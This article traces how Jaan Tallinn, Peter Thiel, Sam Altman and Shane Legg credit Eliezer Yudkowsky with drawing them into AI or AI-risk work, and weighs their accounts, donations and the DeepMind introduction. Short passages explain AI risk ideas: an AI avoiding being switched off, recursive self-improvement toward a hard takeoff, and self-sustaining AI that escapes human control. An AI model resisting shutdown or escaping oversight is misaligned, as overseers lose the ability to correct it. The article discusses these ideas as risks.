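# Donors and AI lab leaders who credit Eliezer Yudkowsky: what they said and what it shows

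## Who gives Yudkowsky credit, and for what

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He is best known for arguing that if anyone builds an AI far smarter than humans with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Yet several people with money or power in the AI industry have publicly said that he helped them get started. One of them, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the technology.

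People who say Yudkowsky influenced what they believed or did can mean quite different things by it. Some of them funded research into the dangers of AI, others funded companies that build AI, and at least two did both.

### From building AI to warning against it

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago and left school for good after eighth grade because of chronic health problems. According to a 2025 New York Times profile by Kevin Roose, published in India by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, he taught himself computer science and joined the Extropians, an online group of futurists. He became fascinated by the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, and wanted to build the machine that would bring it about. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met the teenage Yudkowsky, told Roose that he seemed to think nobody else was smart enough to do it.

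The Singularity Institute began with donations from Brian and Sabine Atkins, and its purpose was to accelerate AI. For a while it was partly a way to pay its founder, Yudkowsky, to work. Its grants in 2002, 2003 and 2004 went to him, according to *SIAI*, an examination of the institute's finances on the forum LessWrong.

Yudkowsky then came to believe that a very intelligent machine would not be kind by default, and that someone would have to design it to be. This became his new goal, which he called "friendly AI", and in 2005 he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to pursue it. From 2006 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, at first with Stanford University and with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky also wrote hundreds of essays on reasoning and AI for the blog Overcoming Bias, founded LessWrong in 2009, and in 2010 began a very long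 Harry Potter fan fiction that taught the same habits of thought to a younger audience.

The institute was small. In February 2011 its staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it had four full-time employees, of whom Yudkowsky earned the most, at about $80,000 a year. A programme of visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month. Under the heading "evangelism", the staff described getting more people interested to lay the groundwork for a team that would one day build a friendly AI. The institute still meant to build one, then, but had put it off.

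By 2022 Yudkowsky had given up on that plan. He wrote in a post that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals match human ones, and announced a strategy of "death with dignity". Some readers took the post for an April Fools' joke. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had turned to policy and public communication, and it called for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case for a halt to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

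A donor who backed Yudkowsky in 2003 was supporting a project to build superintelligence safely, while a donor in 2023 was supporting something closer to a campaign to stop anyone from building it. So when someone says that Yudkowsky got them interested in AI, they may have been drawn in by his early plans to build superintelligence or by his later warnings against it. They may also have read the warnings and come away wanting to build it.

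### AGI, AI risk and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, unlike "narrow" AI, such as a program that can only play chess. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, Goertzel recalled looking for a title for a book of research chapters. He thought his working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel adds that he learned some years afterwards that Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had used the term earlier.

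AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including human extinction. Yudkowsky worries that this could happen even if the AI hates no one, based on two ideas. The first, which he calls orthogonality, is that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so making a system smarter does not make it nicer. The second, instrumental convergence, is that a system pursuing almost any goal may find the same intermediate steps useful, such as gathering resources or avoiding being switched off, and those steps can harm people. The standard example is an AI that is assigned to make paper clips and destroys humanity to get more raw material.

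Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI able to improve its own design could become far more capable in repeated steps. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. A program slightly better than its makers at designing AI would design a successor that is even better at it, and that successor would do the same. If each round is faster or brings a larger gain than the last, the system could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone has time to react, which people in this debate call a "hard takeoff". If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the process may instead slow to a stop.

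Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and donor, were already debating in 2011 how much of the alarm depends on this picture. They discussed it for a week in a phone conversation and emails that GiveWell kept (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky objected that for the institute's work to matter, one had to believe both that a hard takeoff would happen and that it would take the form of a computer rewriting its own source code. He could picture a powerful system that only answered questions, much as Google Maps gives directions without driving the car. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, since anyone could connect it to a simple program with a goal and let that program act on the answers. He put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits".

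### The people and their statements

Four people appear again and again in accounts of Yudkowsky's influence.

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists him as a founding engineer of Skype and a former investor in and director of DeepMind. He has given money to Yudkowsky's institute and to many other groups working on AI risk. He also led the first large investment round in Anthropic, the AI company that went public in November 2026. Forbes now estimates his fortune at more than $20 billion. His fullest account of how he came to the subject of AI risk is in *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (Popular Science, Winter 2018).

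Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir and made the first outside investment in Facebook. His foundation had given MIRI $1.6 million by the time of the Popular Science article, and he was DeepMind's first major investor. In January 2023 he spoke about MIRI to the Oxford Union, a student debating society. The blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the passage.

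Legg started DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Google bought the company in 2014. He had earlier won a $10,000 prize named after the Singularity Institute. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 book on Hassabis and DeepMind, describes how Legg and Hassabis reached Thiel, and the newsletter Millicosm retells the story in *Book Review*.

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He made his statement in a short post on Twitter, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced.

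| Speaker | Date | Where it appeared | Stake in the matter | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | May 2011 | Conversation on file at GiveWell, Karnofsky and Tallinn | Donor to the institute, speaking to a charity evaluator that was assessing it | The institute was the first group to bring the problem of friendly AI to his attention |
| Jaan Tallinn | Winter 2018 | Popular Science | Donor to AI safety groups; former DeepMind investor | Yudkowsky's essays convinced him that superintelligence could threaten human existence |
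| Peter Thiel | January 2023 | Talk at the Oxford Union, in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* | Early funder of the institute, since disenchanted; DeepMind's first major investor | Yudkowsky is a "thought leader" of AI futurism, and his institute went from pushing AI forward to wanting it slowed |
| Sam Altman | 3 February 2023 | Twitter, in Smoking Robot | Runs a company that Yudkowsky wants shut down | Yudkowsky sped up AGI more than anyone, drew people to it, helped DeepMind get funded and mattered to the founding of OpenAI |
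| Shane Legg (in Mallaby's telling) | 2026 | *The Infinity Machine*, in *Book Review* | Co-founder of DeepMind | Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel |

The rows contain different kinds of evidence. Tallinn speaks about himself. In the Oxford passage, Thiel says that he was involved with the institute and describes how it changed, but he does not say that Yudkowsky changed his mind about anything. The row for Legg is a biographer's account, not Legg's own words. The 2011 conversation is close to a record from the time, although Tallinn was looking back about four years to his first reading. Everything else in the table was recalled at least seven years after the events.

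### Four claims that sound like one

Altman's short post opens with a claim about who has accelerated AGI the most, then makes three more specific ones. He wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", which covers Altman himself and an unspecified number of other people. He added that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find money, by way of an introduction, and that he was "critical in the decision to start openai". A reader who accepts one of these claims can easily accept the rest, but they need to be assessed separately because evidence for one does very little to support the others.

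Someone who says "he persuaded me" is better placed than anyone else to make that claim, because it is about their own mind. Good evidence for it would show what they believed beforehand, when they met the argument, and what money, time or reputation they gave up afterwards. Letters and emails from the period are better evidence than interviews. It also helps to know where else the speaker could have met the same idea, since Good had published it decades earlier and others were writing about it. People can also hear an argument without being convinced by it. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was on the 2011 call when Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, and he answered that the whole framework might be "completely off".

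The claim that Yudkowsky "interested many others" is about a group, so the speaker's own story can't settle it. That would take a survey asking people in the field what brought them in, or a search through acknowledgements and job applications, with some idea of how many came for other reasons. People usually offer examples instead, and there are plenty. Roose, in the profile that DT Next carried, says he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story inspired their choice of career. Tallinn told Karnofsky about a Google researcher, Moshe Looks, who had urged AI developers at an Oxford conference to listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. A LessWrong post on the institute's academic standing, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, cites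 the philosopher Evan Williams, whose dissertation names three inspirations, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. The same post concedes that such academics are a minority. These examples show that the effect exists but not how large it is, because nobody collects stories from people who read Yudkowsky and were unmoved, or who joined an AI lab without ever reading him.

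"He connected people" is the easiest of the four to check, because it refers to an event. Emails, guest lists and the memories of both parties can confirm that an introduction happened, and the date of an investment can show whether the money came afterwards. The claim can be true even if neither party agreed with Yudkowsky about anything. It is harder to judge how much an introduction mattered, because that depends on whether the founders had another way to reach the same investor and whether a different investor would have said yes.

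"He changed the course of AI" is a claim about how events would have differed without Yudkowsky. Nobody has observed that alternative, so even sincere statements can't establish the claim, and the evidence has to be indirect. Relevant evidence would include what the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI were planning before they came across him, who else was ready to fund them, and whether other groups were close to the same results. It would also help to estimate how much he changed the timing, because helping a company start two years early is a different achievement from helping create one that would otherwise never have existed.

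The same essays could have led some readers into safety research and others into building AGI, and a single reader could have done one and then the other. So anyone who says that Yudkowsky changed the course of AI also has to say which effect they mean. If they mean the net effect, they need a way to weigh an additional safety researcher against a year less of warning.

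## Jaan Tallinn and other donors who were persuaded by reading

Jaan Tallinn has described at least six times how Eliezer Yudkowsky drew him into AI risk, first in a 2011 conversation that GiveWell kept a record of and most recently on a podcast in April 2026. His account is easier to test than Sam Altman's tweet because readers can check which details stayed the same over fifteen years, and public records show much of what Tallinn did with his money afterwards.

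### An essay, a program and a four-hour meeting

The longest version, in Popular Science, begins in 2007. Tallinn had written the software behind Skype and sold his shares after eBay bought the company in 2005. He was looking for something to do when he came across an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity". It opened with a history of life in ever shorter steps, from the first molecule that copied itself to the invention of the computer, and then predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years. The rest mixed computer code, quantum physics and quotations from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*.

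He soon discovered that its author, Yudkowsky, had written more than 1,000 articles and blog posts. Many were on Overcoming Bias, a blog Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and they were hard to follow because the two men's posts alternated and had long comment threads. So Tallinn wrote a program to collect them, which he described in April 2026 on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. The program put Yudkowsky's posts in chronological order and added a note to each link so that Tallinn could tell whether to click on it. It also cut off each comment thread at the point where Yudkowsky stopped replying. Tallinn read the result on his iPhone for most of a year.

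Then he emailed Yudkowsky, introducing himself as one of Skype's founding engineers. In the lines that Popular Science quotes, he agreed that preparing for general AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". Soon afterwards he flew to the San Francisco Bay Area for other meetings and met Yudkowsky at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, where they talked for four hours. Yudkowsky remembers that Tallinn "actually, genuinely understood the underlying concepts and the details", which he says is very rare. Tallinn then wrote a $5,000 cheque to the Singularity Institute.

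Tallinn gave the meeting a larger role when he told the story in April 2023. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, he recalled testing Yudkowsky's arguments in person, finding no holes in them, and only then asking himself how he could help. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) went further, reporting that he had been a sceptic until the four-hour meeting, which took place in March 2009.

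### Where the tellings differ

| Telling | What he read first | What convinced him | The meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GiveWell, May 2011 | The institute's work, about four years earlier | Not given | Not given |
| Conference in San Francisco, 2018 | Posts on Overcoming Bias | Yudkowsky's clear account of recursive self-improvement | Not given |
| Popular Science, Winter 2018 | "Staring into the Singularity", in 2007 | Most of a year of reading | Four hours at a café in Millbrae |
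| The Cognitive Revolution, April 2023 | Yudkowsky's writings, at the end of his time at Skype | Testing the arguments face to face | "Almost exactly 14 years ago" |
| Semafor, April 2023 | Not given | The meeting | Four hours at an airport restaurant, March 2009 |
| Manifold, April 2026 | Yudkowsky's writings, in 2007 or 2008 | Reading, then the meeting | 2009 |

Whenever Tallinn gives the order of events, he says he read Yudkowsky's writing, then met him, then gave money. The date of the meeting is also consistent across accounts. The two restaurants mentioned are probably the same one, since Millbrae is next to San Francisco's airport.

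Popular Science describes Tallinn coming across Yudkowsky through an essay. At the 2018 conference, the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked him which early arguments had persuaded him most, and he named one he had read on the blog Overcoming Bias. The two accounts are compatible, since he could have found Yudkowsky through the essay and been persuaded most by an argument on the blog.

His email is harder to reconcile with Semafor's report that he was a sceptic until the meeting, because in it he had already called preparing for superhuman AI one of humanity's top tasks. He may still have doubted that the danger was as large or as near as Yudkowsky believed, and wanted to test the arguments before paying anyone to act on them. "Sceptic" is also Semafor's paraphrase. Tallinn himself said that month that he "tried to poke at his arguments".

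The email deserves the most weight because Tallinn wrote it before the meeting, while every other account is a recollection. However, Popular Science prints only a few lines of it and gives no date. On that evidence, Tallinn was persuaded mainly by the reading, and the meeting moved him from agreement to commitment. This fits his latest account, in which he told Hsu that after the meeting "basically I was sold" on the need to do something himself.

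A few smaller details don't match. Popular Science says Tallinn wrote to Yudkowsky after finishing the last of the essays, but on Manifold he says he gave up on catching up because he decided that "this man can write faster than I can read". He also says on Manifold that he was still working at Skype when he found the essays, while the magazine says he had sold his shares and was looking for his next project. He may have sold them in 2005 and kept working there. These differences don't affect the claim that Yudkowsky's writing changed his mind, and some variation is normal in a story told over so many years.

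### What the first essay argued

Yudkowsky did not write "Staring into the Singularity" as a warning, although Popular Science quotes its opening as a prophecy of doom. In *Sites*, his announcement of the essay to a mailing list on 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) promised that it would show how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. He also advertised its "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

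One of its arguments is about speed. Suppose that computer designers need two years of work to double the speed of their machines. Once AIs as capable as humans take over the design work, they run on the machines they are improving. Their first doubling takes two years. After that they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three. The total time is

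2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

which gets closer and closer to four years without ever passing it. On these assumptions, computing speed would grow without limit within four years of the first human-level AI. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published the same argument in 1985.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on assuming that only the designers' thinking speed limits progress. Building a chip factory or running a physical experiment takes time however fast the engineers think. The conclusion also depends on assuming that the hundredth doubling needs no more thought than the first.

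More important for Tallinn's story, the essay treats the singularity as a goal, so it can explain his interest in superintelligence but hardly his fear of it. According to Popular Science, the many articles he read afterwards convinced him that very intelligent machines might exterminate humans or dominate them as humans dominate apes. By then Yudkowsky had changed his mind too. On his website, he now calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier obsolete, including the essay that first caught Tallinn's attention.

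Tallinn read Yudkowsky's writing in chronological order. After the first essay, another reader could have stopped and tried to build an AI as quickly as possible, but Tallinn continued to the posts Yudkowsky wrote after he had shifted from trying to speed up AI to worrying about it.

### The argument that persuaded him

At the 2018 conference, Tallinn was asked which argument had persuaded him most, and he named recursive self-improvement. He said he thought I. J. Good had formulated it first, in 1965, but that he had read it in Yudkowsky's posts, where Yudkowsky argued it so clearly that he "bought into" it. Tallinn is therefore crediting Yudkowsky only with explaining the idea well. The claim is easier to believe because it is fairly modest, and because someone trying to flatter Yudkowsky would have had no need to mention Good.

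Tallinn also says that years of programming gave him a feel for when a thought is complete enough for a machine to follow. When he judges an argument, he looks for places where someone has slipped in a metaphor instead. If he finds no bug, he assigns the argument some probability. He says this helped him evaluate what "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute" were telling him.

His method is good at catching a step that doesn't follow from the one before. But whether an AI's improvements to itself would speed up or peter out is an empirical question that four hours of looking for holes in the reasoning, or a year of reading, can't settle.

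Tallinn seems to have come to a similar view. By 2018 he was hedging across several scenarios, and he said he missed having "one fairly crisp idea of what might go wrong". He still thought an experiment in an AI lab could suddenly produce a system that nobody could turn off. He had also added a scenario in which deep learning, the method behind today's AI, produces systems at or above human level that don't understand their own workings. These systems could not quickly redesign themselves, so there might be no sudden takeoff, but people would still no longer be the best planners on the planet.

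In 2023 Tallinn gave The Cognitive Revolution an argument that doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He said that chimpanzees don't decide what happens to the world because humans are more capable, and that humans are now working hard to give up that advantage. He added that AI research had moved from systems people could understand, such as the hand-written rules of the 1980s, to ones that developers "summon and tame", training a huge model first and finding out afterwards what it is like.

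By April 2026 his main worry was what he calls self-sustaining AI, which can maintain and improve itself without human help. He asked Manifold's listeners to picture an AI company that automates one job after another. It uses its models to write the code for the next models and to help design the chips they run on. Eventually it replaces the chief executive and carries on developing AI with no humans in it. This is still a feedback loop of the kind Good described, but it runs through factories, markets and competition between companies, and doesn't require a single program to rewrite itself overnight.

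Tallinn has changed his mind about how a disaster would probably happen, but in the same interview he still called Yudkowsky "the guy who kind of brought me into this topic" and said he had never seen him be completely off base. When the interviewers asked how likely doom was, Tallinn avoided a direct answer, but he said the chance would be about 80% if he stopped working on the problem and spent his time on his hobby, dancing, instead.

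He also said that his intuition has never caught up with his reasoning, and that he doesn't lose sleep over AI. Some of his friends have urged him to train himself to feel more alarmed, since that might make him more effective, but he would rather not. His account of being persuaded by reading may therefore be literally true, since he accepted a conclusion and reorganised his working life around it without ever feeling it much.

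Some indirect evidence suggests that Tallinn would have taken longer to come to the same view without Yudkowsky. In *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, Tallinn (2025) recalled that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it was in the Bay Area, apart from a few people at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. If that is right, an Estonian programmer in 2007 had few other places to encounter the argument. But Tallinn entered the field through Yudkowsky's writing, so he would naturally have got to know the people closest to it first.

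### How Tallinn persuaded Huw Price

Tallinn thinks his reputation mattered more than the money he gave after meeting Yudkowsky. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he began presenting Yudkowsky's arguments to people who would only listen to someone with a "brand". Co-creating Skype had given Tallinn the kind of brand that Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer with a thousand blog posts, lacked.

Tallinn's main example is Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge. Tallinn says Price had heard the arguments about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) many times without taking them seriously. Price later explained in the New York Times that he changed his mind because somebody known for practical work in software took them seriously. In 2012 Price, Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Tallinn contributed close to $200,000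 at the start.

Price had apparently heard the whole argument before, but not from Tallinn. Hearing it from him can be a sensible reason to reconsider it, since Tallinn had spent a year reading and had no obvious motive to invent a danger. But it also means that Price's conversion adds little support for the case for AI risk beyond what Tallinn's own judgment already provides.

Yudkowsky had some influence on what happened at Cambridge, because without him Tallinn would probably not have been making the case. But Price had already encountered Yudkowsky's arguments, or ones much like them, without effect. Tallinn says the physicist Max Tegmark, by contrast, was already "very primed" for the arguments when they set up the Future of Life Institute. That was in 2014, according to London Futurists, a podcast that interviewed Tallinn in 2023.

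### Where Tallinn's money went

Tallinn's donations, which began with a $5,000 cheque, totalled more than $600,000 by the time of the Popular Science article. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a donor list last updated on 30 April 2026, puts him at $1,631,447. An earlier, undated version put him at $1,085,447, which is $546,000 less.

Both totals include matching funds, which someone else promised to contribute if Tallinn gave, so neither is exactly what he gave himself. Tallinn also gives through intermediaries, which MIRI lists separately. It lists $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to whose 2025 grant round he pledged at least $10 million, and $1,101,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which he worked with from 2017 to scale up his giving. MIRI doesn't show how much of either sum was originally Tallinn's money.

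Still, Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, has received only a small part of what Tallinn gives away. Tallinn reports that his donations in 2024 funded $51 million in grants, plus $2 million in administration and software. The total that MIRI lists under his name, across all years, is about 3% of that year's amount. For 2024, the last year of a five-year pledge, he had promised at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price for ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. That price was $2,100, which made the minimum $42 million. By April 2025 he had made more than $4 million in further grants.

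Tallinn has deliberately spread his donations. By 2018 he was supporting 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, including the Future of Humanity Institute, which had received more than $310,000. His policy was to give a little to people who seemed capable and well-intentioned, then more if they stayed and became productive. He also had a half-serious reason to give quickly. He thought the human economy might well not survive the arrival of human-level AI, which would make any money he still had worthless.

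Besides making gifts, Tallinn invested in companies that were building AI. He says he started talking to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, by walking up to him at a conference. He invested in DeepMind and joined its board, and after that it was easier to invest in other AI companies. By 2023 he had stakes in about 180 start-ups. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", so that founders worried about safety would have at least one investor on their side.

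In an earlier interview with Manifold, Tallinn said that his main constraint was to avoid speeding the companies up, so he was always a small investor. That is hard to reconcile with his leading Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. A lead investor may own only a minor share, but it is difficult to lead a round without helping the company get started, and Tallinn knew this. He told Semafor that it was "great to have this safety-focused thing", but also that "this is proliferation", since one more lab could make the race faster.

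Semafor reports that Tallinn met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, through Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. When Anthropic offered him a chance to influence its board, Tallinn argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, instead of taking one himself. In 2026 he explained that having a seat would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work with the Future of Life Institute.

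By his own account, the strategy has mostly failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Anthropic and the other labs he had backed did not sign. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor a month later. In April 2026, after Anthropic had held back its Claude Mythos model, Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had played a part in the decision. Tallinn said he had not done so directly. He added that each stakeholder's influence had shrunk as the company grew, and that he couldn't make any of these companies do something it didn't want to do.

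Tallinn's giving is good evidence that he means what he says about being persuaded. Few people spend seventeen years and tens of millions of dollars on a danger they don't believe in. His investments are weaker evidence, because they have also made him very rich, and many people with no fear of AI would gladly have made them.

### Large gifts without an explanation

There is much less evidence about what persuaded the other large donors. The first were Brian and Sabine Atkins, whose money started the Singularity Institute in 2000. They don't appear on MIRI's list, which includes only donors who want recognition. They can't have been moved by the warnings that later persuaded Tallinn, because Yudkowsky had not yet written those.

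Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, has given MIRI far more under his own name than Tallinn has. MIRI announced in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) that he had made a surprise gift of 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. He had already given more than $1 million, including a large contribution to a fundraiser in 2017, and his listed total is now $5,411,216. MIRI thanked him warmly but didn't say why he gave. He may have read Yudkowsky closely or trusted friends who had.

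The larger gift that MIRI announced on the same day, about $15.6 million, came from an anonymous donor. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of it in each of the next four years and the remaining $5,592,829 from 2025. The donor has not publicly claimed the gift or explained what led to it.

Among the institute's biggest supporters, MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names several people who made money in cryptocurrency. Besides Buterin, they include two anonymous Ethereum investors, one in 2017 and one in 2026, and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currency systems and has given $773,137. It is hard to judge the effect of Yudkowsky's writing from the dates of these gifts, because the cryptocurrency market also affects when these donors give. MIRI says that its crypto-linked donors have historically given a lot in boom years. When Buterin gave in May 2021, each of his 1,050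 ether was worth about $4,170, roughly twice the lowest price of 2024. A boom can explain why somebody gives in a particular year, but not why they choose MIRI over thousands of other charities, which persuasion might help explain.

The reasons for the most recent gifts are also unclear. MIRI held a fundraiser in December 2025, three months after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people gave $1.8 million in total, and 195 of them had never given before. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million early in 2026, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI published no survey of the new donors' reasons. Some may have given because of the book, and others because AI had been in the news all year or because the Survival and Flourishing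 Fund had promised to match donations up to $1.6 million.

The amount a donor gave doesn't reliably show what the donor believes. The Thiel Foundation's total of $1,627,000 is within $5,000 of Tallinn's listed figure, but Peter Thiel has since become disenchanted with the institute, while Tallinn still speaks of Yudkowsky with respect.

### Holden Karnofsky's different response

In 2011, Tallinn made the case for the institute to Holden Karnofsky, who was not convinced. Tallinn had looked for a faulty step in the argument and found none. Karnofsky objected that it required too many assumptions before the first step, such as a hard takeoff.

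Despite Karnofsky's doubts, the institute later received money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he helped found and lead, which works with Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. MIRI told its supporters at the time that the grant was not a full endorsement, and that Open Philanthropy had set out several disagreements with MIRI's research. A grant of about $7.7 million followed in 2020. Open Philanthropy's total on MIRI's list is now $15,925,143, almost ten times the amount listed for Tallinn.

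The size of a gift does not show how far Yudkowsky persuaded the giver. Tallinn says that Yudkowsky changed his mind, yet Open Philanthropy, which said openly that it disagreed with MIRI's researchers, has given MIRI far more than Tallinn has under his own name. A grantmaker can support research because it might turn out to be useful, even while disagreeing with the people doing it.

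## The introduction that helped DeepMind find its first investor

Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute about as much money as Tallinn did, but his best-known link with Yudkowsky is his 2010 investment of about $2 million in DeepMind, a new London company trying to build AGI. According to most accounts, Yudkowsky had introduced Thiel to its founders. Altman also credited Yudkowsky with this in his 2023 post. The accounts differ on where the founders first talked to Thiel, and several are based on the same newspaper report.

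### The conference Thiel helped to pay for

When DeepMind was founded, Thiel had been backing the institute's Singularity Summit for about four years. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, lists him as the funder of the annual conference. The Summit may not have needed his money by 2010. In February 2011 the institute's staff told GiveWell that the Summit was slightly "revenue-positive", though they may have been counting sponsorship as revenue.

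The conference attracted people who took AGI seriously when few academics or investors did. Sebastian Mallaby, speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, placed it "on the borderline between visionary and weirdo". Shane Legg knew this community better than Demis Hassabis did. According to *Book Review*'s retelling of Mallaby's account, the two went to America in 2010 to look for seed capital. Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

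Thiel therefore met DeepMind's founders through an institute he was already funding. That funding is a large part of why Yudkowsky could introduce anyone to him.

### Two accounts of the first conversation

*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times report (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), describes how Hassabis, then a 34-year-old neuroscientist, walked into a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco town house and saw a chessboard. Hassabis had once been the second-best chess player in the world in the under-14 category, and he knew that Thiel loved the game. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the reporters.

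Hassabis opened by talking to Thiel about the bishop and the knight in chess. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) explains that the two pieces have the same value, but the best players understand that each has its own strengths. Thiel was interested enough to meet Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman the next day.

Mallaby sets the chess conversation at the conference instead. He says Thiel then invited Hassabis to his house for the following day, and Hassabis made his real pitch there. In both versions the two men discuss chess one day and business the next, and the accounts would fit together if the party was for people attending the Summit. The difference matters for judging what Yudkowsky did, because getting Hassabis into a party at Thiel's house would have been a bigger favour than pointing Thiel out to him at the conference.

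The accounts also differ on how easily Thiel agreed. In a 2017 talk quoted by Business Insider, Hassabis said that Thiel decided to invest during the first meeting. He added that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, and that the founders "eventually" persuaded him there were good reasons to stay in London.

Mallaby gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. In June 2026 Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that Thiel was interested but kept his distance, while Nosek was looking for the next Elon Musk and was completely taken with Hassabis. Thiel and the other partners were reluctant to back a company in London. Nosek offered to fly there for board meetings and got the deal through. Thiel may well have liked Hassabis at once and still needed Nosek to persuade him about London. The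 introduction got the founders a hearing, but Hassabis and Nosek still had to secure the investment.

### Who vouches for the introduction

Yudkowsky's own account is one sentence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), where he and Soares write that at a conference "we organized", "we introduced" Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder. They don't name Thiel, but the description fits him. "We" means the institute, so a colleague of Yudkowsky's could have made the introduction. One candidate is Michael Vassar, who ran the institute at some point after the 2008 Summit and was still on its payroll in early 2011.

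The two authors list the introduction among the effects of their work that they regard "with ambivalence or regret". This counts in favour of the claim, because people seldom invent things to regret. But by expressing regret about helping to start DeepMind, the two are also saying that they mattered to it.

Metz and colleagues spoke to more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for their report. They write that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, but don't name a source. It may have been one of the founders, since they quote both Hassabis and Suleyman elsewhere, or it may have been Yudkowsky.

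Mallaby is the third source. He had more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, and he also interviewed Thiel. Yudkowsky appears in his book, but when Mallaby told the story at the book launch, he left Yudkowsky out and said only that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference. He was shortening a long story for an audience, so the omission doesn't amount to a denial, but it does suggest that he sees the introduction as a minor part of the story.

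Other published versions add little. Cade Metz, the lead reporter on the 2023 report, repeated the claim in another New York Times article, available in a repost by Engaged Dharma (*The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, 2025). Kevin Roose's profile of Yudkowsky, carried by DT Next, also came from the Times. Business Insider took its account of the party from the 2023 report, and the wording on LittleSis is close to that report's. That leaves three accounts that may be independent, though Metz could have heard the story from Yudkowsky, and Mallaby could have read Metz.

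| Step | Who attests it | How they could know |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel funded the institute and its Summit | MIRI's donor list; Thiel, who has spoken of his involvement; LittleSis | The institute's own record covers the gifts |
| Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky | Mallaby, as retold in *Book Review* | Long interviews with Hassabis |
| Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel | Yudkowsky and Soares; Metz and colleagues; Mallaby | Yudkowsky took part; the reporters name no source |
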